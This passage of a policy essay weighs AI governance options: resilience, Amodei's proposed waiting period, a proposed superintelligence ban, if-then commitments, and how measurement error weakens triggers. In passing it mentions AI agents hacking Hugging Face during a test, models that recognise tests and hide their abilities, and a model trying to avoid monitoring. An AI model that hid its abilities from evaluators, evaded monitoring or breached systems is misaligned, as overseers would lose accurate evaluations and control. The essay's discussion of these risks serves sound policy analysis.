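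A recent case shows the value and limits of this approach. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November 2026 that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Defenders had time to respond because the company told them, but the danger appeared in a laboratory, before anyone had deployed the models. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face also did so during a test. A policy that waits for deployment would miss such cases unless it counts internal use and testing as deployment.

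Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that people can control AI without first giving it the right aims, and say this doesn't seem particularly hard. The incidents of 2026 are evidence that it is harder than they suggest, though none caused great harm. Resilience is a strong policy against criminals who use AI, especially if AGI comes late and institutions have years to prepare. It offers much less protection against a system that can find new weaknesses faster than people repair old ones.

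### Pacing

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI capabilities had begun to advance too fast for safety work to keep up. His November essay outlines a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed firms would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also face a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days before they could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

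Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

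*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures would gain. The project's model indicates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A 14-day wait for every new model would postpone a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the superhuman researcher by about two months and the white-collar AI by three and a half to five months.

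These figures measure lost time, not safety, so the pause may be worth far more than three days if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal. Still, a rough calculation shows that a few months alone can do little. If a 10% risk of catastrophe halves with each year of safety research, two extra months would lower it to 8.9%, and five months to 7.5%. Lowering it to 1% would take more than three years. Lifland likewise thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one.

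If AGI is benign, delaying it means that people receive its benefits later. On the very optimistic assumption that superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, a two-month delay would lead to about 10 million more deaths, or 0.125% of humanity. If safety research halves the risk every year, the delay would still be worthwhile for people now alive as long as the initial risk was at least a little over 1%. The LEAP experts' estimates are above that threshold, but the sceptics' 2023 estimate of 0.12% is below it.

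David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while firms that make many small custom models can't. This is a good objection to compulsory audits for every model. A revenue threshold like New York's would meet it, but would also exempt small developers whose models anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. The objection is much weaker against the waiting period, which mainly restrains whichever companies are ahead. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, takes a position between Sacks's and Amodei's, arguing that the government should regulate AI but shouldn't leave the design of the rules to Anthropic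 and OpenAI.

Competition is the harder problem. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Like preserving the redwood forest, this keeps a choice open at modest cost. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, warned that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

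Voluntary pacing is therefore fragile, and no law yet supports it. According to VandeHei and Allen, there were no new laws and no real enforcement 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### Prohibition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence in September 2026. Their bill, as summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily come to do so. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Advanced AI development would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules, and companies would then need the agency's approval. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

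The bill's name refers to superintelligence, but a system that only matched people across a broad range of tasks would be AGI by most definitions. Some experts think today's best models already qualify. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Experts can't agree on the definition, so it is a poor basis for prison sentences. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus wants an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, even for several years. But Marcus (2026), *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral.

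If AGI is near and dangerous, a ban that every capable country obeyed would protect people better than any other policy in the table. A ban in one country might only change who builds AGI. Amodei opposes stopping partly for this reason, since he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also opposes it because he expects powerful AI to bring great benefits and believes companies can build it safely. Sanders and Casar would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, but their pause would begin there before other countries had agreed to anything.

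Ord is more hopeful about an agreement. He told Wiblin that the dangers will become more visible as AI improves, and that people who call verification impossible have often thought about it for less than a day. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union needed to prove that they had given up nuclear bombers, and someone eventually suggested sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Countries might similarly destroy equal numbers of AI chips, or build chips that stop working unless they report their location.

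Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause, because development resumes by default after a pause, whereas a moratorium continues until society finds a compelling reason to lift it. He accepts that a moratorium could backfire, because companies might accumulate chips and gather just below the limit, ready to race once it ended. But the moratorium might also become normal and discourage investors from betting on its repeal. Governments could also restrict chipmaking equipment. Nobody has evidence on which outcome is more likely. The risk of a race is probably greatest if AGI is late, because companies would have decades to accumulate chips.

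If AGI is far off, a ban on superintelligence would sacrifice little at first, because nobody could build it anyway. The bill's pause on advanced AI would sacrifice a lot from the start, whenever AGI arrives. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It has not passed, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto it. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority.

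### If-then commitments and automatic triggers

People who disagree about dates may still agree on what should happen if AI reaches a certain level. Karnofsky developed this idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a specified dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Someone who expects the ability to appear in 2050 can accept the promise today, because it requires almost nothing until then. The promise is less attractive to someone who expects the ability soon but thinks it harmless.

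Sarma and colleagues doubt that such "trip wires" should set off a policy automatically, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what they mean once AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They instead recommend triggers that prompt officials to reconsider their assumptions, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Models can already finish a week's work, so reaching a three-week project would take 1.6 doublings of task length, or about six months at the recent pace.

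The weak political response to past milestones is cited as a reason for caution, but it could equally support Karnofsky, since no government had committed to respond. METR's review of Anthropic is better support for caution, because the company's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold without posing much catastrophic risk. In that case, an automatic ban would have been excessive, but a duty to review the evidence would have been appropriate. A reasonable compromise is a mild, temporary automatic response that gives officials time to decide whether to do more.

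### A waiting period from start to finish

Amodei's waiting period could work this way. He proposes the restriction, its length of 60 to 90 days, and an agency that can extend it. The other details here are one possible design.

- Measurement. Before a company uses a new model in its own research, a licensed tester estimates the model's 50% time horizon on private tasks.
- Threshold. The waiting period applies if the horizon is at least 1.5 times that of the last model that went through one.
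- Decision. A federal agency rules on the tester's report within a week. The company can appeal, but has to wait in the meantime.
- Response. For 90 days, the company may not use the model to make future models more capable. Staff may still test it, secure it and use it for safety research, while embedded evaluators check the computer logs.
- Exit. The restriction ends after 90 days unless the agency publishes a specific reason to extend it, such as an unexplained attempt to avoid monitoring, along with what the company must do to have it lifted.

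The threshold is measured against the last model that waited, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by improving in small steps. Two 1.4-fold improvements would each fall below the threshold but together nearly double the horizon.

A relative threshold also adjusts to the pace of progress. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a company reaches the threshold about every two months, so its researchers nearly always work with models about three months behind its best. If horizons double every two years, the company has to wait only once every 14 months. The rule would therefore be a small burden if AI progress proved slow, and people who disagree about timelines could accept it.

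### How measurement error and slow laws defeat a trigger

Time horizons are hard to measure. METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for one model in early 2026 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. If these errors follow a bell curve and the tester knows the older model's horizon exactly, a new model with twice the horizon would not have to wait about a third of the time, while a model no better than the old one would have to wait about a quarter of the time. Cutting the error to 0.3 doublings would reduce those rates to about 8% and 3%. Alternatively, the law could make every new frontier model wait unless the company showed that the model was no more capable than the old one. This would cause more needless delays but fewer missed dangers.

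A quantity that is easy to measure may not indicate danger at all. California's law, as passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold. The company's staff could count the operations perfectly and still learn little about what a model can do. Models that recognise a test might also hide their abilities, and adding more test tasks would not correct that error.

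Legislation may be too slow even when the measurement is sound. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, about 18 months before the first audits. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow 32-fold in that time, so a model at a fixed 40-hour limit when the bill was signed would have successors that could do 1,280-hour tasks by the first audits. Lifland's estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait makes what he calls a generous assumption, that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, a law that passes late that year will miss the period it was meant to slow down.

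These failures compound. If the test detects two-thirds of the models that should wait, the agency acts in time on 80% of those, and companies obey in 90% of the cases where it does, the trigger stops only 48% of the models it should. Congress could improve the odds by creating the agency now and letting it revise the test without a new law. That would give officials more discretion, which companies may fear and lobbyists may exploit. Slow legislation is a much smaller problem if AGI is decades away, though officials would then have to keep a rarely used rule working.

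### Dividing effort between early and late AGI

A government can adopt several policies at once, and funders can support work with different deadlines. In the essay for Forethought, Ord recommends giving early AGI more weight than its probability would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little to hedge against early AGI. He sees the opposite danger among people who already work on AI risk, who may stop hedging against early AGI and bet on it instead.

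Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. In his early 2026 essay, he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book would keep roughly 80% of its expected value. If p is the chance that AI arrives before a project has an effect, the project must be worth at least 1/(1 − p) times as much as a quick alternative. That is 1.25 times when p is 20% and five times when p is 80%. Someone persuaded by the AI Futures Project's most recent forecasts would therefore reject many projects that Ord would fund.

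Slow projects can pass even a demanding test because some grow. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members. But few people work on AI safety today, so an extra person may achieve more now than later, and Ord says this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time, after accounting for both effects.

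People can specialise instead of each dividing their time in these proportions. Ord told Wiblin that he would prefer this, with some people preparing for AGI next year and others for AGI after 2040. A ministry could do the same by assigning one team to emergency plans for the next two years and another to treaty verification, which may need a decade of research.
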